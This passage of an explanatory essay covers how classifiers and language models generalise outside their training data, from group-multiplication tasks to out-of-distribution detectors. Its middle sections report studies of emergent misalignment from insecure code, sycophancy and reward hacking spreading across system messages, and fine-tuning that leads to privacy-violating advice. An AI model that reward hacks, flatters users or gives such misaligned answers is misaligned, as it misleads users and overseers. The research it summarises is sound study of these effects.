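One of the operations belongs to S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Half of these are even, meaning that an even number of swaps can produce them. Each of the others is an even one combined with one particular swap, so we can describe any rearrangement by an even rearrangement and a switch that is on when that swap is included. The other group, A5×Z/2, has the same 120 elements but combines the even rearrangements and the switches separately. In S5, when the first element's switch is on, the swap also alters the second element's even rearrangement.

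The two operations therefore always agree when the first switch is off, and occasionally agree when it is on. They agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 possible pairs, or 55%. Wu and Jaburi trained their networks on exactly those pairs. Each network had one hidden layer and chose among 120 labels, one for each possible result.

The nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong on every new pair in this task, whichever operation is the true one. The input has one coordinate for each possible first element and one for each possible second element, so a new pair is at distance √2 from every training pair that shares one of its elements and at distance 2 from every other pair. The closest training pairs therefore differ from the new pair in just one element, and in any group, changing just one of the two elements changes the result.

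| Two possible operations | Networks | Learned the first | Learned the second | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5×Z/2 | 100 | About 4% | About 6% | About 90% |
| S4 and A4×Z/2 | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

S4 and A4×Z/2 are similar groups, each with 24 elements. With only 100 networks, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. The larger experiment shows a clear preference for S4, which was 13 times as common as A4×Z/2. But the networks usually fitted the training pairs and followed neither operation elsewhere.

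The networks didn't settle on one operation, but they did generalise beyond their training examples. When Wu and Jaburi trained networks on a random 60% of the pairs on which S5 and A5×Z/2 agree, every network also got the remaining 40% right. Generalisation was unpredictable only on the pairs where the two operations disagree.

Even a network that has learned one of the operations may later lose it. Wu and Jaburi first taught networks S5 from a random sample of all its pairs, then continued training them on only the ambiguous pairs. About 7% of the networks partly lost S5 while still answering every ambiguous pair correctly.

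### Three measures of simplicity

If a network tends to find the simplest rule that fits, some measure of simplicity should predict which operation it learns. Wu and Jaburi couldn't find a measure of a group's complexity that did so consistently. One comparison does fit the idea. When the options were a commutative group of 96 elements and a similar group that isn't commutative, networks learned only the commutative one, which is simpler in that the order of the elements doesn't matter.

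They also measured the total size of the weights, the final training loss and the local learning coefficient of the 10,000 trained networks from the S4 experiment. A network that reaches a low loss with small weights is efficient in the sense that it doesn't need large weights to produce confident answers. The local learning coefficient describes how the volume of nearby weight settings shrinks as the permitted excess loss, meaning loss above the minimum, is reduced. The volume is roughly proportional to a power of the excess loss, and the coefficient is the exponent. If the coefficient is 10, permitting a tenth as much excess loss shrinks the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰. A lower coefficient means that more settings of the weights work almost equally well, which is one way for a solution to be simple.

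Networks that learned S4 tended to have lower values on all three measures than those that learned A4×Z/2. However, many networks that learned neither also had a low loss and a low coefficient, perhaps because they had learned another simple rule. The coefficient was closely correlated with the training loss, and the loss was moderately correlated with the size of the weights. Wu and Jaburi therefore couldn't tell which kind of simplicity mattered, or whether any kind caused the preference.

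### Choosing the simplest rule on purpose

A designer can also build in a preference for simplicity. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, study a learner that chooses its parameters β to minimise

(average training loss) + λR(β)

where R measures complexity, for instance as the sum of the squared parameters, and λ sets how much complexity counts.

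Ge and colleagues were motivated by an image generator they trained on pictures of circles that were large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background. The training set contained four of the eight combinations, and the generator also drew the other four correctly. In a simpler version, they trained a small network to copy three numbers from input to output. The training examples were near four corners of a cube, and the network also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained more than 100 other networks to copy near the first four corners but, in almost every case, to give altered outputs near the rest. These networks had larger weights.

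That result supports the idea only weakly. The comparison networks had to fit 400 extra examples, most of which broke the simple pattern, so it isn't surprising that they needed larger weights. The result doesn't show that copying needs the smallest weights of all the rules that fit the first four corners.

The theorems assume that the true rule is the simplest one that fits the training distribution, as the experiment suggests. In one version, every other rule that fits is more complex by at least a fixed amount Δ. Given enough examples, the learner's extra loss on distant queries then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. One part of the bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples that part. The theorem also requires that the training loss curve upward in every direction around each solution, and that any other low point in the loss be clearly worse.

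The other version allows rules whose complexity is arbitrarily close to that of the true rule, as long as their parameters are also close. If the complexities differ by Δ, the parameters must be within Δ^τ of each other, where τ is at least 9. For a difference of 0.5, they must be within 0.002. The extra loss then shrinks a little more slowly, in proportion to n^(−0.93) when τ is 9, apart from a logarithmic factor.

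Ordinary neural networks violate both conditions. Swapping two hidden units, with their connections, gives different parameters but the same predictions and the same total weight. Ge and colleagues recognise this problem in a simpler case, where β and −β are equivalent, and suggest treating equivalent parameters as one, but leave the proof to future work.

The larger problem is the assumption that the true rule is the simplest. This assumption fails in the earlier example of geometric skew, where the smallest weights that fit all the examples let an unreliable feature change the label of q.

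### Simplicity depends on the language

Which rule looks simpler depends on the coordinates. Both "A if x is positive" and "A if x is greater than max(0, y − 12)" fit the nine examples, and the first looks simpler. In the coordinates u = x − max(0, y − 12) and v = y, the second rule becomes "A if u is positive", and the first becomes "A if u + max(0, v − 12) is positive". The nine examples have the same coordinates in both systems, because none has a y above 10, so a learner that finds the widest-margin line gets the same weights in both. Those weights give q the label A in the original coordinates but B in the new ones, where q is at (−3, 20).

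Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A description that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. The rule "A if sin(αx) is positive" has only one adjustable number, α, yet with the right α it can produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

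Any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that any assignment of prior probabilities has a code that gives the most probable options the shortest descriptions. An option with probability 1/1,024, for example, gets a 10-bit description. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs, but *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that, on finite data, program length can match any measure of simplicity if the programming language is chosen to fit.

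Short descriptions do come with a guarantee for familiar inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider a learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit n examples perfectly. If the true rule has a description of L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most

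(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a true rule that can be described in 100 bits and 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most 0.74% with 99% probability. This holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, because at most 2¹⁰⁰ rules can have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer in any language, however strange those rules are. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly stress that the classical theorems depend on how flexible a whole class of rules is, not on whether its members are simple. They know of no theorem that connects an individual rule's simplicity to good generalization regardless of the language.

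Two description languages can therefore give similar guarantees for inputs like the training data and still select rules that disagree at q. The shortest rule may also be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues describe a language model that solves a problem in steps, with everything it has written so far in its context. If an intermediate value always equals the final answer in training, the model can learn to copy that value. Copying may have a shorter description than doing the calculation, even though the model could represent both. They compare this with a model that solves each part of the problem in a separate context that doesn't include the value. Separating the contexts in effect changes the description language, because a rule that depends on the hidden text can no longer be described in it.

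## Language models trained in one context and tested in another

Language models take text as input, so we can't measure how far a query is from the examples as we did with points and pictures. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an identification number. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than like token 9,000. If we instead give every possible token its own coordinate at each position, any two texts that differ in one token are √2 apart. "Delete the old files" is then as close to "delete the only files" as it is to "delete the ancient files".

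It isn't clear what it means for a prompt to be "far" from a language model's training data. Defining far texts as those the model assigns a low probability is nearly circular, because it uses the model's own output to decide which texts are unfamiliar to it. The probability is also a single number, so it can't show which of two groups of examples a text is closer to.

### Distance between internal representations

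A more useful measure compares the numbers that a model computes as it processes each text. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last token can reflect everything before it, so researchers often use it to represent the whole prompt. They usually compare two such lists, a and b, by their cosine distance:

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

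The cosine distance between two lists of numbers is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In the nine-example case, q is at a cosine distance of 0.06 from (−1, 10) and 0.76 from the closest example of A. Cosine distance ignores length, so it can show which group a prompt resembles, but not how far out the prompt lies.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested whether similarity of representation predicts where a learned behaviour will spread. They fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models on 1,000 questions and answers in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, such as storing research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about cases where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as questions about a mobile app's user data.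 After fine-tuning, the share of bad answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%, depending on the model.

In the original models, the hidden states for questions about research data and app data were almost as similar as those for pairs of training questions, although a person would see the two as different subjects. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect without removing it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause. When Bakman and colleagues made the training questions' hidden states less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, bad answers became much rarer in most settings. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well, which may account for part of the improvement. A language model had written each test question to match a training example, so the two sets were also similar by design.

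People are bad at predicting which contexts a model will treat as similar. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour outside their apparent subject. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset caused, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86% on the same sample. The search for these datasets favoured ones with unexpected effects, so people would probably do better on typical training data.

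### How widely a behaviour spreads

Developers often put a system message before the user's words, such as "You are a helpful assistant", to set the model's role. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what happens when a model learns a behaviour under one system message and then runs under others. They taught four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins in answers to all kinds of questions
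- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- sycophancy, measured as confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about common divisors
- reward hacking, here writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

They trained a separate copy of the model for each behaviour under each of 15 system messages. With two starting models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured the narrowness of each result as

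(rate of the behaviour under the training message) − (average rate under other messages)

For example, a Qwen model that learned to mention goblins under the message "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56% of answers under that message and 39% under others, a narrowness of 17 points. In another experiment, the averages for three different training messages were 64% under the training message and 0.4% under others, a narrowness of more than 63 points.

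Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's default persona, meaning how it behaves without a system message. (This is unrelated to the constant output that image classifiers approach on unfamiliar inputs.) They propose that the default persona also influences behaviour under every other message. In their account, training under a message that produces a similar persona changes the default persona too, so the trained behaviour spreads widely to other messages. Training under a more distinctive message mostly changes behaviour under that message alone.

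Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how distinctive each message was. They placed it before 10,000 passages of web text and averaged the hidden states at the last token, then did the same without a message. They calculated the cosine distance between the two averages, using a band of middle layers. Behaviours spread more narrowly when the message was farther from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged across the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations, which depend less on extreme cases, were 0.60 and 0.47. (The paper's abstract links narrowness to similarity, but its results link it to distance.) The link was stronger for some behaviours than for others. They present distance as a way to rank training contexts, not to calculate how far a behaviour will spread.

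They also changed the distance directly. Before teaching a behaviour under a "playful mentor" message, they trained the model to respond under that message as it would under another message or with no message. The table shows, in percentage points, the narrowness of three behaviours the model learned afterwards.

| Responses matched beforehand | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
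|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Those without a message | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Those of an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Those of a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Moving the message closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, which is better evidence than the correlation alone. But the size of the change didn't closely follow distance. Matching the default removed 94% of the distance, yet the goblins stayed mostly confined to the training message.

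The opposite intervention kept behaviours from spreading as widely to other contexts. Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen to reward hack under the system message "You are a helpful assistant" while penalising any change in its responses without a system message. The rate of reward hacking under other system messages fell from 70% to 11%, although the penalty applied only when there was no system message.

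The study measures distance from the training message to the default, not to the message used in the test, so none of this shows that a behaviour spreads most to the contexts closest to the training context. A closer comparison is a support vector machine with a narrow kernel, where changing an example's coefficient affects only nearby points but changing the offset affects every point.

### Frequency, likeness of context and order

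*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests which examples prevail when a training set teaches conflicting behaviours. It uses a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user can also start giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a system message that requested the answer in a code template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

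| Model and share of insecure code | Ordinary prompt | Code template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Similarity of context matters much more here than frequency. When a training set was 90% insecure code and 10% conversations, the conversations were enough to prevent almost all misaligned answers to ordinary questions, which would not happen if the majority prevailed everywhere. With no conversations in the set, training on insecure code does lead to misaligned answers to such questions. The nearest-neighbour rule would give the same pattern, since every question's closest training example would then be insecure code. But the models had already learned to behave well before fine-tuning, so the conversations may only have preserved that behaviour.

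The privacy experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples didn't reliably reduce the bad advice, but adding 50 good answers about privacy reduced it to the original models' level.

Frequency matters more when the contexts are the same. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The wording of a problem gave no clue to which kind of solution would follow, so no example was a closer match than another. When the incorrect solutions followed one consistent rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models had essentially no preference. When 60% of the solutions were incorrect, the models favoured the incorrect solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were incorrect,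 they favoured it in 90%.

The order of training also matters. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. Even with the code template, the rate fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the template. The later training therefore mostly outweighed the earlier training, but misaligned answers remained slightly more common in contexts that resembled the insecure-code training.

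Facts that change over time also create conflicts, because a model may learn that two people hold the same office. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. When the question gave no date, the models favoured the previous holder in 53% to 54% of cases. The older name may have appeared more often in the training text, but Hossain and colleagues didn't count appearances.

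When a model favoured the old name but could produce the new one, adding a date to the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of cases. These figures overstate how often dates help, because a case counted as a conflict only if a date favoured the new name. They still show that a small change of context can override a model's usual answer.

A prompt can also contradict what a model has learned. Models are often more likely to repeat a memorised fact if its subject is common in the training data, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that this effect varies between models and that rephrasing the question can substantially change the result. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on contradictory facts. They found that competition between the answers usually appeared in the last few layers, but found no evidence of components that resolve conflicts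 in general.

### Training on stories about AI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested how widely the effects of a larger set of documents extend. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later training for particular skills. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behave well. A second copy received the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third received neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training, which rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks but included no safety training.

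The tests most like the training documents were multiple-choice questions, some of which had been starting points for the documents. As expected, the copy trained on good behaviour scored highest and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored lowest. The scores differed less on questions derived from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents.

In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects on most tests. Both copies of the model trained on extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them, so stories about bad behaviour didn't make the model worse. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject at all may have made failures easier to recognise. The three copies had similar average scores in tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

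Reasoning training also appears to have reduced the harm from the bad stories. OpenAI writes in its summary that the harm tends to disappear after this stage, even on tests close to the documents, but its detailed results still show the expected order on the multiple-choice questions. On all but one of the conversation tests, scores improved as reasoning training continued, and the improvement was larger than the effect of the documents.

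The results fit the idea that an effect fades with distance from its training data, but they don't show that distance is the cause. OpenAI judged how close each test was to the training data by the test's content and origin, not by the model's hidden states. The tests also involved different tasks, such as choosing an answer about a fictional AI system and completing a piece of code.

### Different answers at different checkpoints

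The previous experiments each began with a particular model, but the result can depend on how far through training the model is. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (versions saved during the initial training on text) of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new sum. Both continuing the sequence and doing the arithmetic fit the examples, so the model could follow either rule.

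The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% of these sums right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none at 2.19 trillion, and 82% at 2.21 trillion. Each interval added only about 1% to the training so far. Wen and colleagues found similar switches on other tests, including some that set a surprising but true claim against a claim that merely sounds true.

Scores on standard tests stayed steady, so the models weren't losing ability overall. A single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the switching but didn't eliminate it. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple ways of solving a task compete with more general ones for limited capacity inside the model, and that recent training data determines which the model uses. In a preliminary test, they continued training a checkpoint on data chosen to favour either arithmetic or continuing the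 sequence. Each choice steadied the results in the intended direction, while the switching continued with randomly chosen data.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during training. Results from fine-tuning one checkpoint may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same data would affect another.

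### How far the comparison with groups of points holds

The comparison with geometric groups is exact for one training step in one layer. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W, and the model trains on a text whose input to that layer is h₁. A step of gradient descent changes W by an amount h₁ᵀg, where the list g depends on the error. For another text, with input h₂, the layer's output changes by

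h₂(h₁ᵀg) = (h₂ · h₁) g

As in a linear model, the dot product determines how strongly one example affects another. Texts with similar hidden states therefore undergo similar changes, and Bakman and colleagues propose this as the explanation for their results.

Over a whole training run, the comparison is only approximate because fine-tuning also changes the hidden states. Training a classifier in the nine-example case doesn't move the points, but fine-tuning reduced the distance between the playful mentor message and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The order of the examples also made a large difference to GPT-4o, but it makes no difference to the nearest-neighbour rule, a majority vote or the widest-margin line.

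Calling a fine-tuning set a "group" is only an analogy. The classifier trained on the nine examples has no other data, but a fine-tuned language model has already learned from a vast amount of other text. We usually can't tell whether a prompt is far from all of that text.

Labels are also hard to apply to these experiments, which measured how often a behaviour occurs. Even with the code template, most of GPT-4o's answers weren't misaligned, so labelling each test by the most common kind of answer overall would give the same label with and without the template. The experiments didn't trace a boundary between contexts either, so they don't directly test region membership.

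## Declining to answer, keeping several answers or asking for a label

When a learner can't determine whether q is an A or a B, it can leave q unlabelled, keep both answers open, or request a label from a paid annotator. Whether one of these is better than a guess depends on how serious a mistake would be and how likely the guess is to be right.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right label earns r, a wrong label costs c, and leaving the query unlabelled earns a. If the learner's best guess is right with probability p, answering earns pr − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than a whenever

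p > (a + c) / (r + c)

The experiment that used the OCS as a cautious default gave a reward of 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the confidence threshold for answering is 4/5. If wrong labels carried no penalty, the threshold would be zero and guessing would always be better than abstaining. Rocha and colleagues point out that forced-choice tests score abstentions and wrong answers alike, so abstaining has value only in real use, when the surrounding system can act on "unknown".

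With two labels, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the learner should never abstain unless its confidence threshold for answering is above 50%. If abstaining scores zero, the threshold is above 50% only when the penalty for a wrong label is larger than the reward for a right one.

Asking an expert who is always right earns r − k, where k is the price of a label. Replacing a with r − k gives a confidence threshold of 1 − k/(r + c), above which the learner should answer for itself. With the same rewards, the threshold is 90% if a label costs 0.5 and 98% if it costs 0.1. If a label costs more than 1, abstaining is better than asking.

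At q, the widest-margin line gives label A a probability of 99.3%, while the round Gaussians give label B near certainty. Suppose the learner assigns probability w to the line being the right model and 1 − w to the Gaussians. The probability of A is then about 0.993w. With a threshold of 80%, the learner should answer A only if w is above about 81%, and B only if w is below about 20%. At equal weights, the better guess would lose about 1.5 on average, so the learner should abstain.

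Each model's confidence hardly affects this result, because the doubt is about which model to use. Both models label all nine examples correctly, so the examples can't determine w. The value of w has to come from other knowledge, such as what makes a mushroom poisonous.

The formula also requires p to be accurate, meaning that guesses made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduces experiments from 2019 in which confidence became a worse guide to accuracy as test images became more corrupted. This happened with several methods of estimating confidence, but the effect was smallest with ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained networks.

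### Nearest-neighbour detection

A learner can also measure how unfamiliar a query is and abstain beyond some limit. Valdenegro-Toro describes this as a separate classification task, in which a function scores each input and those above a threshold count as out-of-distribution. Detection can take far more examples than labelling, as in the example of the squares divided into tiles, but a query as remote as q should be easy to detect.

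Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the kth nearest training example as the score. Their method has four steps:

1. Run every training image through a trained network and keep the features from the layer before the output.
2. Divide each list of features by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Do the same for the query and find the distance to its kth nearest training example.
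4. Reject the query if this distance exceeds a threshold that would accept 95% of familiar images.

Setting the threshold requires no OOD images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, the method wrongly accepted 29% of OOD images, compared with 38% for a method that fits a Gaussian to each class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it wrongly accepted 55%. Training the network to place images of the same class closer together reduced the method's error rate to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet.

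On ImageNet, the share of OOD images accepted was 61 percentage points higher when feature vectors were not divided by their length. Familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so the vectors of two familiar images can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

In the nine-example case, the same step of dividing each point by its length would hide what makes q unusual. Before division, no example is more than 5 units from its nearest neighbour, while q is 11.7 units away, so a threshold based on the examples would reject q. After division, q is only 0.34 from (−1, 10), while the training example (−1, 0) is 1.27 from its nearest neighbour. The point (50, 200) also becomes identical to q. This matters less for images, because unfamiliar images differ mainly in content rather than scale.

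Sun and colleagues prove that their rule is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is familiar. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense part of the training data. Real OOD inputs need not be spread out this way, and many fall among the training features.

### How well detectors work now

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, such as animals similar to those in the training set, from far-OOD inputs, such as close-up textures.

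Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested eleven detectors on eleven ImageNet networks. The nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD images and 90% on far-OOD images, even though they chose k to give the best result on the test data. Their own score combines an image's distance from the nearest class average with how much its distances from all the class averages vary, and it reached 82% and 94%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this score accepted 60% of near-OOD images and 29% of far-OOD ones.

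In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the best detectors for three networks similarly reached 78% to 81% on near-OOD images and 93% to 96% on far-OOD ones. A detector that works for one network can fail on another. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that ASH-S, one of the best two detectors on a standard convolutional network, had an average AUROC of about 23% on two transformers, so it usually scored familiar images as more unusual than OOD ones.

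A detector can look better than it is when it is fitted and tested on examples from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, which gave an AUROC of 98.9% for the ImageNet networks. When they fitted it to other OOD datasets instead, AUROC fell to 91.7%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. Their own score, which needs no OOD examples, reached 80.8% on those networks. The fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets, which is little help with a query from a new source.

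### An added class and training for low confidence

A classifier can instead have an extra label for "unknown". If its output grows faster than the outputs for the known labels, it must eventually win. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, achieve this by squaring the network's features. If G(x) is the list of features in the last hidden layer, the outputs are

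known label c: w_c · G(x) + b_c

unknown: w · G(x)² + b, with every weight in w positive

The square applies to each feature separately. To train the extra label, they add a set of unrelated inputs and minimise

(loss on the labelled data) + λ × (loss on the unrelated inputs, all labelled "unknown")

If a ReLU network's affine pieces meet a mild condition, its confidence in "unknown" provably approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. For other networks, it has been proved only that the confidence in a known label can't approach 100%, so it could still settle at 99.9%.

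The widest-margin network for the nine examples has two features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Suppose the outputs are x/2 for A, −x/2 for B and 0.1x² − 5 for "unknown".

| Query | Output for A | Output for "unknown" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | −4.6 | A |
| q = (5, 20) | 2.5 | −2.5 | A |
| (10, 40) | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| (50, 200) | 25 | 245 | Unknown |
| (5, 2,000) | 2.5 | −2.5 | A |

The theorem holds along the ray through q, but the prediction becomes "unknown" only at twice q's distance from the origin, and q itself gets the label A with 98.7% confidence. The point (5, 2,000) is much farther away and also gets A, because the features don't depend on height. The theorem guarantees what happens in the limit along each ray, but not how far out it happens.

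Outlier Exposure, a method from 2018, also uses unrelated inputs, but instead of adding a label, it trains the network to give every known label the same probability on them. In an illustration by Rashid and colleagues, confidence falls just outside the data, as intended, but rises again farther out. The extra training changes the network's outputs near the unrelated inputs, but beyond them a ReLU network's outputs are still piecewise affine. For the same reason, an ordinary "unknown" label without the squared features has no guarantee far from the data.

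*Open-Category Classification* proposes a more direct remedy, penalising a classifier for the share of input space that it assigns to known labels. A straight boundary assigns the whole plane to A and B. With the penalty, their regions would shrink toward the examples, and q would probably fall outside both. A second penalty on complicated shapes would keep the regions from shrinking to nine separate points. The examples don't determine how far each category extends, so that would depend on the balance between the two penalties. The paper reports no experiments with this method. Measuring the regions is easy for a decision tree but very hard for a neural network.

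### Distance and doubt

All these detectors treat unfamiliarity as a reason not to answer, but a query's distance from the data doesn't determine how uncertain its label is. The point (0, 0) is only 1 unit from an example of each label, yet its label is uncertain because it lies exactly on the widest-margin line. If we knew from chemistry that every mushroom with a positive first coordinate is edible, the label of q would be certain even though q is far from the data.

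Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped, and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 54%.

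Low confidence doesn't reliably show that a point is far from the training data, because it measures doubt about which known label is right. A network trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurred photograph that could be either, even if it resembles many training examples. The same network may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains a feature that usually separates the two animals.

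To find out how well any distance measure could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate them on the harder datasets. Using only the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of a common distance measure by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and Outlier Exposure don't remove the problem.

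### Distant queries that an exact rule settles

Rocha and colleagues constructed a task in which distance is a misleading sign of doubt. The learner must predict sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 examples in a quarter of a ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. The distant queries are between 2.2 and 4 units from the origin.

A search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations recovered the function exactly. Since the sine repeats every 2π, a query has the same answer as any example whose x² + y² differs from its own by 2π. For example, a query 3 units from the origin has x² + y² = 9. Subtracting 2π leaves 2.72, which corresponds to a distance of 1.65, well inside the training ring. This rule matches 56.3% of the distant queries to values within the training range. The formula's error on them was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

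These settled queries were farther from the training data than the rest, averaging 1.16 units from the nearest example compared with 0.82. If we pick one query from each set at random, the settled one is rated more doubtful 69% of the time by distance and 67% of the time by disagreement among six neural networks. The networks were also badly wrong on both sets, with errors more than four times as large as we would expect from their disagreement.

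This result depends heavily on having the right class of rules. The training examples cover only 61% of one period, so they don't include any repetition. The repetition comes from the sine, one of the operations available to the search. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula that still scored clearly better than its rivals. The only warning was its imperfect fit to the examples. The examples contained no noise, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15 would have produced a similar misfit even with the right formula.

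The 56.3% figure also depends on how much of the rule the learner assumes. A learner that assumes the whole formula can answer every query. One that assumes only that the function depends on x² + y² and repeats every 2π can answer 56.3%. With neither assumption, the examples don't determine the answer to any distant query, as with the sine and its Taylor polynomial. Rocha and colleagues accept that what data determine depends on the class of rules considered. Their experiment shows that a learner can't use distance in place of knowing that class, but it doesn't give the learner a way to check that it has the right one.

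Networks can agree with one another and still be wrong, for a related reason. In another test, ordinary ReLU networks were trained on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. Beyond the training range, their average error was 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% of that, because they continued in similar straight lines.

### Training classifiers to disagree

An ensemble is more informative if its members represent different explanations of the data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several classifiers to agree on labelled examples but differ on unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive in use. They then use a few extra labels to choose among the classifiers.

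The lines x = 0 and y = x both separate the labels of the nine examples, with A to the right of each line, but x = 0 gives q the label A and y = x gives it B. An ordinary ensemble of widest-margin classifiers would contain only x = 0, however many members it had.

Lee, Yao and Finn use one network with shared layers and several output layers, called heads. Training minimises

Σ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

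CE(fᵢ) is the cross-entropy loss of head i on the labelled examples, so every head must fit them. MI is the mutual information between the labels that two heads predict for the unlabelled inputs:

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ))

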